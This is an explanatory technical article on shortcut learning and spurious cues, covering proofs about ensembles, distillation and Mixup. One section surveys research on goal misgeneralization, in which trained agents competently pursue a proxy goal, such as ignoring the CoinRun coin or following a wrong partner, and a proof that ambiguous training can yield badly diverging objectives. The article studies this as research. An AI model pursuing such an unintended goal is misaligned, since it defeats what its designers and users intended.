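# Which of Several Predictive Cues a Trained Model Relies On, and Goal Misgeneralization

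## Cues, proxies and what training data leave undecided

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples in which several properties usually correlate with the right answer, and it may rely on any of them. Which one it uses makes little difference while new inputs resemble the training examples, but can matter a great deal when they don't. Researchers study this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and, for systems that act in an environment, goal misgeneralization.

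The standard example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground then both give the right label every time. For a cow on a beach, the first rule gives "cow" and the second "camel", and the training photographs don't determine which rule the classifier should have learned. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a milder version of the example, in which only most of the cows stand on pasture. Real systems fail in much the same way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study based on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, describes recognition algorithms that correctly handle cows on Alpine pastures but miss or mislabel cows on beaches.

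A *cue* is any property of the input that helps predict the label; many papers call it a feature. The animal is the *intended cue*, the one the designer wants the model to rely on. The ground is a *proxy*, or shortcut, which matches the intended cue in training but can differ from it later. A cow on sand is a *conflict example* because the two cues predict different labels. *Out-of-distribution* inputs come from a different source or mixture of situations than the training data. They need not be conflict examples. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass may be unlike anything in training, but both cues still predict the same label.

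Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data; a cue that gives the right label for nine examples in ten has a predictivity of 0.9. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input, whatever its predictivity. A cue is more available when it has a larger scale or covers more pixels, and less available when a model must undo a complicated transformation to recover it. In a photo of a cow, grass fills much of the frame with one colour, while the cow's shape changes with every pose. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls background colour "a very easy signal to use", and using it barely hurts the loss. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a set of small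 artificial benchmark problems, includes a cow and camel task that reproduces this imbalance by multiplying the animal's signal by 0.01 and the background's by 1.

### What training rewards

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which start at random values. Gradient descent repeatedly runs some examples through the network, uses a *loss* to measure how bad the outputs are, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The loss depends only on the answers, so a right answer based on the grass gets the same loss as one based on the cow.

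For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, also called log-loss. The network gives each class a raw score, a *logit*; a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct label received. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, one score is enough. Multiply the score by the label and the result is the *margin* m, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the example moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. The loss on that example is

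log(1 + e^(−m)).

The example pulls on the score with a strength equal to the slope of this curve, 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. At m = 0, where the network is undecided, the strength is 0.5. At m = 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker, and at m = 10 it is below 0.00005. An example that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing more to learning.

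This matters for the cows because the network would have to learn the shape of a cow from the same photographs that show the colour of grass. If it learns the colour first, margins on those photographs grow, the photographs contribute less to the gradient, and the weights that would respond to shape receive little further signal. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the effect under that name. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) points out that with losses of this exponential type the gradients shrink as training goes on, so a spurious component that the weights absorbed early can take exponentially long to remove.

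The gradient never quite reaches zero, however, because a larger margin always means a slightly lower loss. Training therefore keeps increasing margins long after every answer is right.

### Complete and incomplete correlation

Under *complete correlation*, two cues agree on every training example. The two animals and the two backgrounds make four possible kinds of photograph, but the training data contain only two.

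| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | In the training data. Animal rule: cow. Background rule: cow. | Absent. Animal rule: cow. Background rule: camel. |
| **Camel** | Absent. Animal rule: camel. Background rule: cow. | In the training data. Animal rule: camel. Background rule: camel. |

The usual check on a trained model is to measure its accuracy on a random part of the data set aside before training. Here that held-out part, like the rest, contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, so the animal rule and the background rule both score 100% on it. A million more photographs collected in the same way would still include no cows on sand or camels on grass. A single labelled example of either combination would help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which trains models to disagree with one another, remarks that one labelled cow in the desert is enough to choose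 between the two rules.

Under *incomplete correlation*, the cells that are empty under complete correlation hold a few examples. The cow and camel task in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* has two parameters, the share s of animals that are cows and the share p of animals that stand on their usual ground. Cows on grass then make up p·s of the data, cows on sand (1 − p)·s, camels on sand p·(1 − s) and camels on grass (1 − p)·(1 − s). With equal numbers of each animal and p = 0.9, cows on sand and camels on grass each make up 5% of the photographs. With p = 1, the correlation is complete. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cows stand on pasture and another where 90% do. Data like these do favour the animal over the ground. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that in the 80% case grass cannot be what "cow" means, because a fifth of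 the cows are not on it.

Training often fails to find the intended cue even when the labels favour it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens even in a linear model. Each input had 300 numbers: an intended cue that was always right, a proxy that was right 90% of the time but ten times larger in scale, and 298 numbers of noise. Puli and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the proxy was right only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% on the test. It had classified most of the training examples by the proxy and fitted the exceptions through their noise, in effect memorizing them. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as margins grow. Because the proxy is so large,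 a small weight on it produces a large margin, and combining the proxy with memorized noise reaches the required margins with smaller weights overall than relying mainly on the intended cue.

A held-out test would have given a warning in that experiment. The model was right on about 90% of new examples where the proxy agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not. On held-out data with the training mixture of nine to one, its accuracy would be roughly 84%, well short of the 100% that the intended cue allows. Breaking the results down by combination of proxy and label would have shown where the errors lay. If the proxy had agreed with the label in every example, a held-out test of this kind would have given no warning.

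Sometimes a proxy also improves prediction on the training distribution because it carries information that the rest of the input lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the best possible predictor for those images would use the ink. That predictor would still be useless for patients whom no doctor has examined yet. The paper calls this a structural failure, and more or better optimization on the same data does not fix it. In the cow and camel example, by contrast, a model that relies on the animal loses no accuracy, and the only difficulty is getting training to produce such a model.

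### The set of near-optimal functions

The idea that data can leave the answer open has a short formal statement. Let F be the set of functions a model can represent, and let the *risk* L(f) be the average loss of a function f over the training distribution. For a small number ε, Lee and colleagues define the ε-optimal set as

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

With complete correlation, this set contains the animal rule, the background rule and any number of blends of the two. Because the risk is an average over the whole distribution, not just the training examples, every member also does well on held-out data, so held-out data can't distinguish between them. The model that Puli and colleagues trained falls outside the set for small ε, since it errs on about 16% of fresh examples from its own training distribution. Those errors came from finite data and a poor inductive bias (the tendency of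 a training method to favor some solutions over others). If the loss counts errors, the background rule belongs to the set even without complete correlation, as long as 1 − p is at most ε, so a proxy that fails rarely enough is for practical purposes as good as one that never fails.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They retrained image, medical, language and health-record models with changes as small as a new random seed. The retrained models performed equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which are evaluations that probe one particular behaviour. These differences are evidence of underspecification, because if the failures had come from a proxy that was optimal for the training data, every run should have shown the same defect.

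Agreement between runs does not show that the data determine which cue a model relies on. All the runs may learn the same proxy because it is the more available cue. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of ordinary ensembles, groups of models trained on the same task, because each member has the same bias towards simple functions. D'Amour and colleagues write that an underspecified pipeline returns an arbitrarily chosen predictor from the near-optimal set. The choice is arbitrary in that nothing in the data justifies it, but the training method may still produce some predictors far more often than others.

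### When the proxy is a goal

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Cues can coincide here too, and the agent may appear to have learned a different goal from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define *goal misgeneralization* as an agent keeping its capabilities out of distribution but pursuing the wrong goal. For example, their agent for the video game CoinRun ran expertly past the coin it was supposed to collect. They say that training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and that some proxy reward must correlate with the intended reward during training and diverge from it afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they are not sufficient, because the agent may still learn the intended goal.

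Goal misgeneralization is different from a loss of skill. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still moved through the obstacles skilfully, but it kept following the partner and collecting penalties, even though it could see them. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. It was also the worse one, because the agent scored well below zero, while an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 on this task.

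A wrongly specified reward is also a different problem. If designers reward an agent for making people happy and it drugs them, the agent does well by the reward as written, and the fault is in the reward. The sphere agent, by contrast, had been rewarded only for the correct order, and it did badly by that same reward.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues require that the model get low reward while appearing to pursue some goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which seems better because it excludes failures caused by a lack of skill. They use "goal" to mean a task that the model's behaviour performs well, and their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

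Complete correlation has an exact counterpart for agents. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every training distribution. In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate. Predicting correctness and predicting what the engineer would write are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may return an agent that misgeneralizes if two conditions hold. The environment must be ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges badly from it outside training, and training must be able to return any agent that is capable on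 the training distributions. The result depends heavily on the second condition, and it shows that misgeneralization is possible without estimating how often it happens.

When a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the true goal, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides training levels into *distinguishing* ones, where pursuing the proxy can reduce true reward, and *non-distinguishing* ones, where it never does. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best, it can therefore stop at the proxy-seeking policy when α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the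 corner in one maze out of a hundred, a mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

These two results concern which outcomes are possible. Other proofs analyze training itself and identify a mechanism, but only in simplified settings. The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of the weights, with two classes and two interacting features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) treats a two-layer network on data where the true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ and the proxy is a simple linear feature. The conclusions are certain under these assumptions, but only experiments can show whether a large model trained on natural data behaves the same way.

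Controlled experiments isolate causes, because the experimenter decides which cues exist and how they relate. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compares training on a balanced dataset with training on the same examples when some are repeated. Any extra reliance on the proxy must therefore come from the repetition. A Redwood Research project, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, applies the four-cell table to language models by training a classifier to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then testing it on Spanish prose and English code. Such experiments can show which of two cues a model relies on and under what conditions, but they can't show how often real training data contain such a pair, because the experimenter chose the cues.

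Reports of particular failures show that goal misgeneralization happens, sometimes in systems that nobody built to demonstrate it. Shah and colleagues, for example, describe their sphere agent as a case found in the wild. Such reports are weak evidence of how often it happens, since people write up the failures they notice. The goal that researchers attribute to a system is also a hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that more than one objective may fit the behaviour they observed, and they had to run further tests to choose between two of them.

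## Proofs for equally good cues: chance at the start of training decides

Even when two cues are equally predictive and equally available, a trained network may rely on one and hardly respond to the other. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, prove that the random starting weights of a simplified network decide which cue it learns. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random seed improves accuracy, and to do so they had to work out which cues a single network misses.

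### An example with four cues

Allen-Zhu and Li's smallest example has two classes, say cars and cats, with two cues each. Headlights or wheels alone are enough to identify a car, and eyes or ears alone are enough to identify a cat. In 80% of the car pictures, both headlights and wheels appear at full strength. Another 10% show only headlights, and the last 10% show only wheels. The cat pictures are divided in the same way. Every picture also contains one cue of the other class at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye. Allen-Zhu and Li call the pictures with both cues *multi-view* and the remaining 20% *single-view*.

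Headlights and wheels are both real parts of cars, so neither is a proxy. But a network trained on the multi-view pictures can classify cars by either cue, just as a network can recognize cows by the animal or the grass when every cow in its training pictures stands on grass.

Gradient descent quickly teaches the network one cue per class, say headlights for cars and eyes for cats. These cues are enough to classify 90% of the training pictures, namely all the multi-view ones and half of the single-view ones. As the margins on these pictures grow, they stop contributing to the gradient, which leaves only the cars with nothing but wheels and the cats with nothing but ears. These are too few to teach the network the missing cues, so it memorizes them through the random noise that makes each picture unique. The network ends with 100% accuracy on the training pictures but 90% on new ones, because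 the noise it memorized doesn't recur in a new picture of a car with only wheels.

Under another random seed the network might learn wheels and ears. It would also score 90%, with its errors on different pictures.

### The formal model

The theorems concern a large number k of classes and inputs cut into k² patches, each patch being a vector with very many entries. Every class i has two cues, the vectors v_{i,1} and v_{i,2}. All 2k cue vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so a weight that moves towards one cue does not change its response to any other. An example with label y arises in these steps:

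1. The example contains both cues of class y, and each cue of the other classes with a small probability.
2. Each of these cues occupies a fixed number of patches. Such a patch equals z·v, the cue vector times a strength z, plus random noise and faint traces of other cues. All the remaining patches contain only noise and traces.
3. With probability 1 − μ the example is multi-view. The strengths of each correct cue then add up to at least 1 across its patches, and those of a cue from another class to at most 0.4.
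4. With probability μ the example is single-view. One correct cue, picked at random, has a total strength of at least 1. The other has only about ρ = k^(−0.01), and cues from other classes are faint as well.

The share μ of single-view examples shrinks as the number of classes k grows. The training set has k^1.2/μ examples, so about k^1.2 of them are single-view. With 1,000 classes, that is about four single-view examples per class, two for each cue.

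A linear classifier fails on such data. Each trace has a strength of at most k^(−1.5), but k² patches contain them, and together they can reach √k, far more than the signal. The network therefore has to ignore small inputs, and its activation function does this. The score for class i is

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩),

where each of m neurons has a weight vector w_{i,r} and compares it with every patch x_p by an inner product. The function σ is a smoothed ReLU (the ordinary ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged). With a small threshold c,

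- σ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0,
- σ(z) = z^q / (q·c^(q−1)) for z between 0 and c,
- σ(z) = z − (1 − 1/q)·c for z ≥ c.

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly use q = 4, but their proofs cover any constant q of at least 3. They train with plain gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss over the whole training set, starting from random Gaussian weights.

Theorem 1 shows that, with a probability that approaches 1 as k grows, a single network classifies every training example correctly and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. For almost every class it has learned exactly one of the two cues, so it classifies the multi-view examples correctly and misclassifies the half of the single-view examples that show the other cue. The learned cues vary between seeds, but the error barely does, because each class is effectively a separate random draw and the network misclassifies the same number of examples whichever cue it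 learns.

### Why a small lead becomes decisive

At the start, each neuron's random weights overlap slightly with the headlight vector and slightly with the wheel vector. The outcome depends on the largest overlap with each cue among the class's m neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li show that early in training, each of these largest overlaps grows at each step by an amount proportional to the slope of σ at its current value. When q = 4 and the overlap is below the threshold, the slope is proportional to the cube of the overlap, so an overlap twice as large grows eight times as fast.

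A simplified equation illustrates the consequence. It leaves out the noise, the other classes and the loss, and keeps only the cubic growth:

dw/dt = w³, with the solution w(t) = w₀ / √(1 − 2w₀²t).

Suppose the headlight weight starts at 0.11 and the wheel weight at 0.10. In the equation, the headlight weight goes to infinity at t = 1/(2 × 0.11²), about 41.3, when the wheel weight has reached only about 0.24. The wheel weight would go to infinity at t = 50, but in the network it never takes off, because once the headlight weight passes the threshold, its growth becomes steady, the multi-view pictures get large margins, and the gradient that both weights depend on fades.

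The outcome depends on each weight growing faster than in proportion to its size. Under dw/dt = w, the headlight weight would stay 10% ahead forever, and when it reached 1, the wheel weight would be at 0.91. With an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is constant for positive inputs, the gap in this toy example would stay at 0.01. The smoothing in the proof therefore both suppresses the traces and amplifies small leads.

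If the cues differ in strength, the equation becomes dw/dt = S·w³, where S measures how strongly the cue appears in the data, and the take-off time is 1/(2·S·w₀²). A weaker cue can still win if its starting weight is large enough. The condition in the proof has this form. Let Λ_a and Λ_b be the largest starting overlaps with cues a and b of a class, and let S_a and S_b be the averages, over multi-view training examples, of the summed q-th powers of their patch strengths. Cue a belongs to the set of winning cues if

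Λ_a ≥ Λ_b · (S_b / S_a)^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + 1/log² m).

The last factor adds a small safety margin to exclude near ties. At most one cue per class can satisfy the condition, and with high probability one does. Every quantity in the condition is fixed before the first training step.

Suppose wheels appear 10% more strongly than headlights and each cue fills a single patch. With q = 4, S is then 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 times as large for wheels, so headlights need a starting overlap √1.46 ≈ 1.21 times as large as that of wheels to win, ignoring the safety margin. In the toy equation, wheels starting at 0.10 would take off at t ≈ 34.2. Headlights starting at 0.13 win because they take off earlier, at t ≈ 29.6, while headlights starting at 0.11 lose.

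Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker cue gets such a start with probability at least m^(−O(1)), where m is the number of neurons. The probability therefore falls no faster than some fixed inverse power of m, though this bound can be small. Chance has less influence in a wider network because the largest of many random overlaps varies less, in relative terms, than the largest of a few.

### Making a network learn both cues

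Averaging networks with different seeds into an ensemble recovers the missing cues. For a car with only wheels visible, the members that learned wheels give "car" a high score. The members that learned headlights give every class a low score, so the average still favors "car". By Theorem 2, an ensemble has a test error of at most 0.001μ, and the number of members it needs grows only as a power of log k. The theorem assumes fairly narrow networks, so that each network's chance of learning the weaker cue doesn't become too small for an ensemble of this size.

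A single network of the same size can also represent all the cues, but ordinary training does not push it to learn them all. *Knowledge distillation* adds this pressure by training a student network to match a teacher's output probabilities, for example 90% cat and 10% car, on the same training pictures. These probabilities are called soft labels, in contrast to the hard label "cat".

A picture of a car may also contain something slightly like a cat's ear. An ensemble that has learned all four cues then gives car and cat scores in the proportion 2 to 0.1, where the 0.1 comes from the ear. A student that recognizes cats only by their eyes gives 2 to 0. It has nothing left to learn from the hard label, but it is slightly wrong by the soft label until it responds to ears. The student can therefore learn about cats from car pictures that had stopped contributing to the gradient. By Theorem 3,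 a student distilled from the ensemble also reaches an error of at most 0.001μ.

The teacher can also be a single network of the same design, and the procedure is then called *self-distillation*. In the version that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, two networks train separately, and then one of them, the student, continues training to match the other. If the two cues of each class are equally strong, the networks have learned different cues in about half of the classes. The student ends with both cues in those classes and still has only one in the rest. It therefore misses about a quarter of the single-view examples instead of half, and Theorem 4 bounds its error at 0.26μ.

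Changing the training data is another way to get the same effect. *Mixup* trains a network on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where the two inputs are always weighted equally. Each class again has two cues, but where one is strong, the other is weak.

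A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a car picture contains headlights at strength β and wheels at strength 1 − β, with β varying between 0.1 and 0.9, and the model weights headlights by a and wheels by b. The picture's score is then aβ + b(1 − β). Ordinary training can push the loss towards zero by increasing a alone, since every car has some headlight. Under Midpoint Mixup, a blend of a car and a cat has the label "half car, half cat", and the loss is lowest when the car and cat scores are equal. Since every car is blended with every cat, all cars must get the same score to minimise the loss. Because β varies between pictures, this requires a = b. If β were the same in every picture, many unequal weightings would also satisfy the condition.

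Chidambaram and colleagues then prove that, in a two-layer network much like the one above, ordinary training learns exactly one cue for all but a vanishing share of the classes, while Midpoint Mixup learns both cues for every class. They count a cue as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly after the other cue is set to zero. They also report that in practice ordinary training of the linear model learns both cues. This fits the toy equation, in which a small lead becomes decisive only when growth is faster than proportional.

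Their theorem is closer to the case of complete correlation than Allen-Zhu and Li's, because every example contains both cues. A model that misses one cue therefore does no worse on held-out data, and can do worse only on new inputs that lack the cue it learned.

Chidambaram and colleagues imitated that situation with real images. They attached an image from a different class to every training image as extra colour channels, always pairing the same classes. They scaled the true image by a random number between 0 and 1, and the attached image by one minus that number. At test time they blanked the extra channels. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error was 69.3% after ordinary training and 53.6% with Midpoint Mixup. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the errors were 27.8% and 22.3%. The usual Mixup, with random proportions, did at least as well on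 both (53.4% and 18.5%), so the exact midpoint seems to matter more for the proof than for the result. Mixup often improves accuracy on unaltered images too, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with the attached cue.

Unlabelled data can also help. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends the multi-view analysis to FixMatch, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. When the network is confident about a lightly altered unlabelled image, FixMatch uses its prediction as the label for a heavily altered copy, for instance one with a large square masked out. In the proof, the network first learns one cue per class from the labelled images, as in Theorem 1. It can then label most unlabelled images correctly, and when the mask hides the learned cue, only the other cue predicts the label. These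 images come to dominate the loss, so the network learns the second cue. FixMatch classifies nearly all single-view examples correctly, compared with only about 50% for supervised training on the same labelled data.

The proof assumes that heavy alteration removes one cue at a time and that unlabelled examples greatly outnumber labelled ones. In experiments on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, FixMatch reached 77.3% accuracy and supervised training reached 63.8%, but FixMatch also used the rest of the training images. When both methods used the same images, the gap shrank from 13.5 percentage points to 4.5.

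To test the mechanism more specifically, Li and colleagues masked the region that contributed most to the network's own prediction, rather than a random square. This should hide the learned cue more often. With 400 labels and masks 4 pixels wide, the change raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.7%. With masks 16 pixels wide, half the width of the image, the gain was only about half a point. This fits the theory, because a large random mask will often cover the learned cue anyway.

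### Evidence from real images

We can't list the cues in a photograph as we can list the vectors in the theoretical model, so the evidence that ordinary image data have this structure is indirect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained residual networks, a common design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table compares the theorems with the CIFAR-100 accuracies of two of these networks, the second much wider than the first.

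| | Test error in the theorems | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One network (mean of 10)** | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| **Ensemble of 10** | at most 0.001μ | 76.9% | 84.7% |
| **One network distilled from the ensemble** | at most 0.001μ | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| **One self-distilled network** | at most 0.26μ | 73.1% | 83.6% |
| **Sum of networks trained jointly** | no theorem | 68.9% | 81.8% |

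On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-34 ensemble gained less, from 93.7% to 95.0%. In each column the methods rank in the order the theory predicts, but the sizes of the gains do not match. The theory predicts that a distilled network will recover the ensemble's entire gain, but the distilled ResNet-34 recovered about 40% of it and the wider network about 70%.

The last row shows a test of whether the ensemble does better merely because it is larger. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the outputs of several networks (ten for ResNet-34, four for ResNet-28-10 because of memory limits) and trained the sum as one model. It had the same parts as an ensemble of that size, but it scored below a single ResNet-34 and barely above a single ResNet-28-10. According to their theory, once any part of the jointly trained model has learned headlights, the loss on most car pictures falls for all parts, so training no longer pushes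 any of them to learn wheels. Networks trained separately can learn different features because each has its own random start.

The same comparison gave the opposite result for linearized networks, in which training only reweights features fixed at the start. For one such model on CIFAR-100, a single copy reached 31.9% accuracy, an ensemble 38.3% and a jointly trained sum 41.5%. Distillation from the ensemble gave no improvement. The ensemble of linearized networks helps by supplying more features, which a single copy cannot learn. An ordinary network can learn the features it is missing, but does not when trained on hard labels.

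The ten ordinary networks also had nearly the same scores on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. This matches Theorem 1 and is evidence against the idea that an ensemble merely makes up for a few badly trained members. D'Amour and colleagues also found that their retrained models scored equally but behaved differently. In the multi-view model, this result follows from the proof.

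To test whether images contain redundant cues, Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of an intermediate layer in a trained network and used it as the input for new networks. In one case, this input had 64 channels, each recording a different feature of the image. Networks that received all 64 reached 76.1% accuracy on average, and their ensemble reached 79.6%. Networks that received only 8 channels still reached 69.2%, and an ensemble of eight of them reached 78.2%. An eighth of the channels is therefore enough to classify most images, as the multi-view hypothesis requires. Each member of the second ensemble had a different eighth, so together they covered all 64 channels, which helps explain the ensemble's higher accuracy. When the members instead received averages over groups of eight channels, the ensemble reached only 72.9%.

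A control with artificial data supports the claim that the benefit of ensembles depends on the structure of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li drew inputs from Gaussian distributions, or mixtures of them, and labelled them with small random networks. Such inputs have no separate cues that are each enough to identify a class. Ensembles gave almost no benefit across dozens of settings. In one, the best single network scored 68.7% and the ensemble 68.5%. Comparing an ensemble with the best of ten networks rather than their average slightly understates its benefit, but accuracies varied between runs by only about half a point to one point, too little to hide a gain like the five points on CIFAR-100.

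If distilled networks have already learned nearly every cue, ensembling them should add little accuracy. Ten ResNet-34 students distilled from the original ensemble averaged 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and their own ensemble reached 75.6%. The gain from ensembling fell from five points to two. The theory predicts a drop, but the students evidently still differed in ways that helped the ensemble.

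### The dispute over repeated self-distillation

The most direct challenge comes from repeating self-distillation for several rounds, with each student becoming the teacher of the next. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) reason that if each student adds its own cues to its teacher's, accuracy should rise with every round. They tested this on CIFAR-10 in twelve settings, which combined two network designs, training with and without strong image augmentation, and three weightings of true labels against soft labels.

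The first round improved mean accuracy in eleven of the twelve settings, even though the teachers were more accurate than those in earlier work. Later rounds did not reliably improve it further. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, with a weight of 0.2 on the true labels, went from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Accuracy rose in all three rounds in only two settings, both with augmentation.

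If each class has two equally strong cues and each round draws one independently, the share of single-view examples that a network misses would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so each gain in accuracy would be half the previous one. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the next two would be about 0.12 and 0.06, which are hard to detect in three runs with standard deviations of around 0.1. Allen-Zhu and Li had also noted that repeating self-distillation adds very little. Small later gains are therefore consistent with the theory, but a loss counts against it, and without augmentation the ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 0.2 points in the second round under all three weightings. The rule that a student keeps its teacher's cues and adds its own must therefore be incomplete.

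Pham and colleagues also found that students distilled from ensembles of two to nine networks improved as the ensemble grew but always performed worse than the ensemble itself. They count this shortfall against the multi-view hypothesis. It contradicts Theorem 3 if one reads the theorem as a description of real networks, though Allen-Zhu and Li's own results show the same shortfall. The students' improvement with ensemble size is to be expected if larger ensembles pass on more cues.

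Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but flatness alone does not explain the results either. On CIFAR-10, first-round students sat in flatter regions than their teachers, and further rounds did not make them flatter still. This fits the accuracies better than the idea that students keep gaining cues with each round. But on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the first round raised accuracy from 95.2% to 95.9% while both measures of curvature rose, meaning the network was less flat. The second round produced by far the flattest network, but accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, a method that explicitly searches for flat minima beat the self-distilled ResNet-18 (96.25% against 95.80%), although the self-distilled network was flatter.

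None of these experiments tests whether the random seed decides which cue a single network learns. Self-distillation follows only indirectly from that claim and could fail for unrelated reasons.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems describe the limit of very many classes, and some of their quantities approach that limit slowly. The "missing" cue in a single-view example has strength k^(−0.01), where k is the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes its strength is still 0.93. The appendix also allows smaller values, such as k^(−0.2), which is 0.25 for 1,000 classes. The four-cue example falls outside the theorems as stated, because it has only two classes and a fixed 20% of its pictures are single-view. Allen-Zhu and Li say that for few classes the proof needs more cues per class, and each network would learn a subset of them.

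The assumption that there are few single-view examples matters more for practice. The network could learn the missing cue from these examples, but the proof assumes so few of them that the network memorizes them before it learns the cue. The proof does not cover a data set in which half of the car pictures show only wheels. Those pictures would keep contributing to the gradient after the network had learned headlights, so it would probably learn both cues.

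The proof assumes that the cue vectors are orthogonal or overlap only slightly. Cues in real images can overlap a good deal, and then a network that learns one has partly learned the other. The proofs also treat cues as vectors already present in the input, which a single layer of weights can match. A deep network has to build its detectors for wheels and headlights over many layers that share weights, and the proofs don't show that chance at the start of training has the same influence there. Allen-Zhu and Li's heat maps show ten ResNet-34 networks recognizing the same cars by different parts, which suggests that chance has some influence in deep networks but doesn't measure how much.

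The result about single networks depends on hard labels and on the cues being roughly equal in strength. It no longer holds when distillation or Midpoint Mixup removes the hard labels. The weaker cue has a realistic chance of winning only if the two strengths differ by at most a constant factor. If the difference is too large for a favorable initialization to offset, the same cue wins with nearly every seed, so an ensemble also misses the weaker cue.

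## Proofs for unequal cues: the stronger one slows the learning of the other

When one cue is much stronger than the other, the random seed hardly matters. A linear classifier with two inputs shows why. The label y is +1 or −1, the proxy equals 4y and the intended cue equals y, so the two cues agree on every training example and differ only in size. The classifier's score is w₁ times the proxy plus w₂ times the intended cue, and both weights start at zero.

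In a linear model, each example changes the weights in proportion to its own inputs. With the cross-entropy loss, the change is

(Δw₁, Δw₂) ∝ (4, 1) / (1 + e^m),

where m is the margin. Examples of both classes push the weights in this same direction, so the weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1 for as long as training lasts. Once they have reached 4a and a, the proxy adds 4 × 4a = 16a to the margin of a training example and the intended cue adds a. The proxy therefore supplies 16/17 of the score. On a conflict example the margin is a − 16a = −15a, so the classifier gets every conflict example wrong, and more confidently the longer it trains.

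A larger input gets a larger weight, which then multiplies that larger input, so a proxy B times as large as the intended cue supplies B²/(B² + 1) of the score. Random starting weights would change little. Training only adds to the weights along the direction (4, 1), so any initial preference for the intended cue stays the same size while the learned part becomes larger than it.

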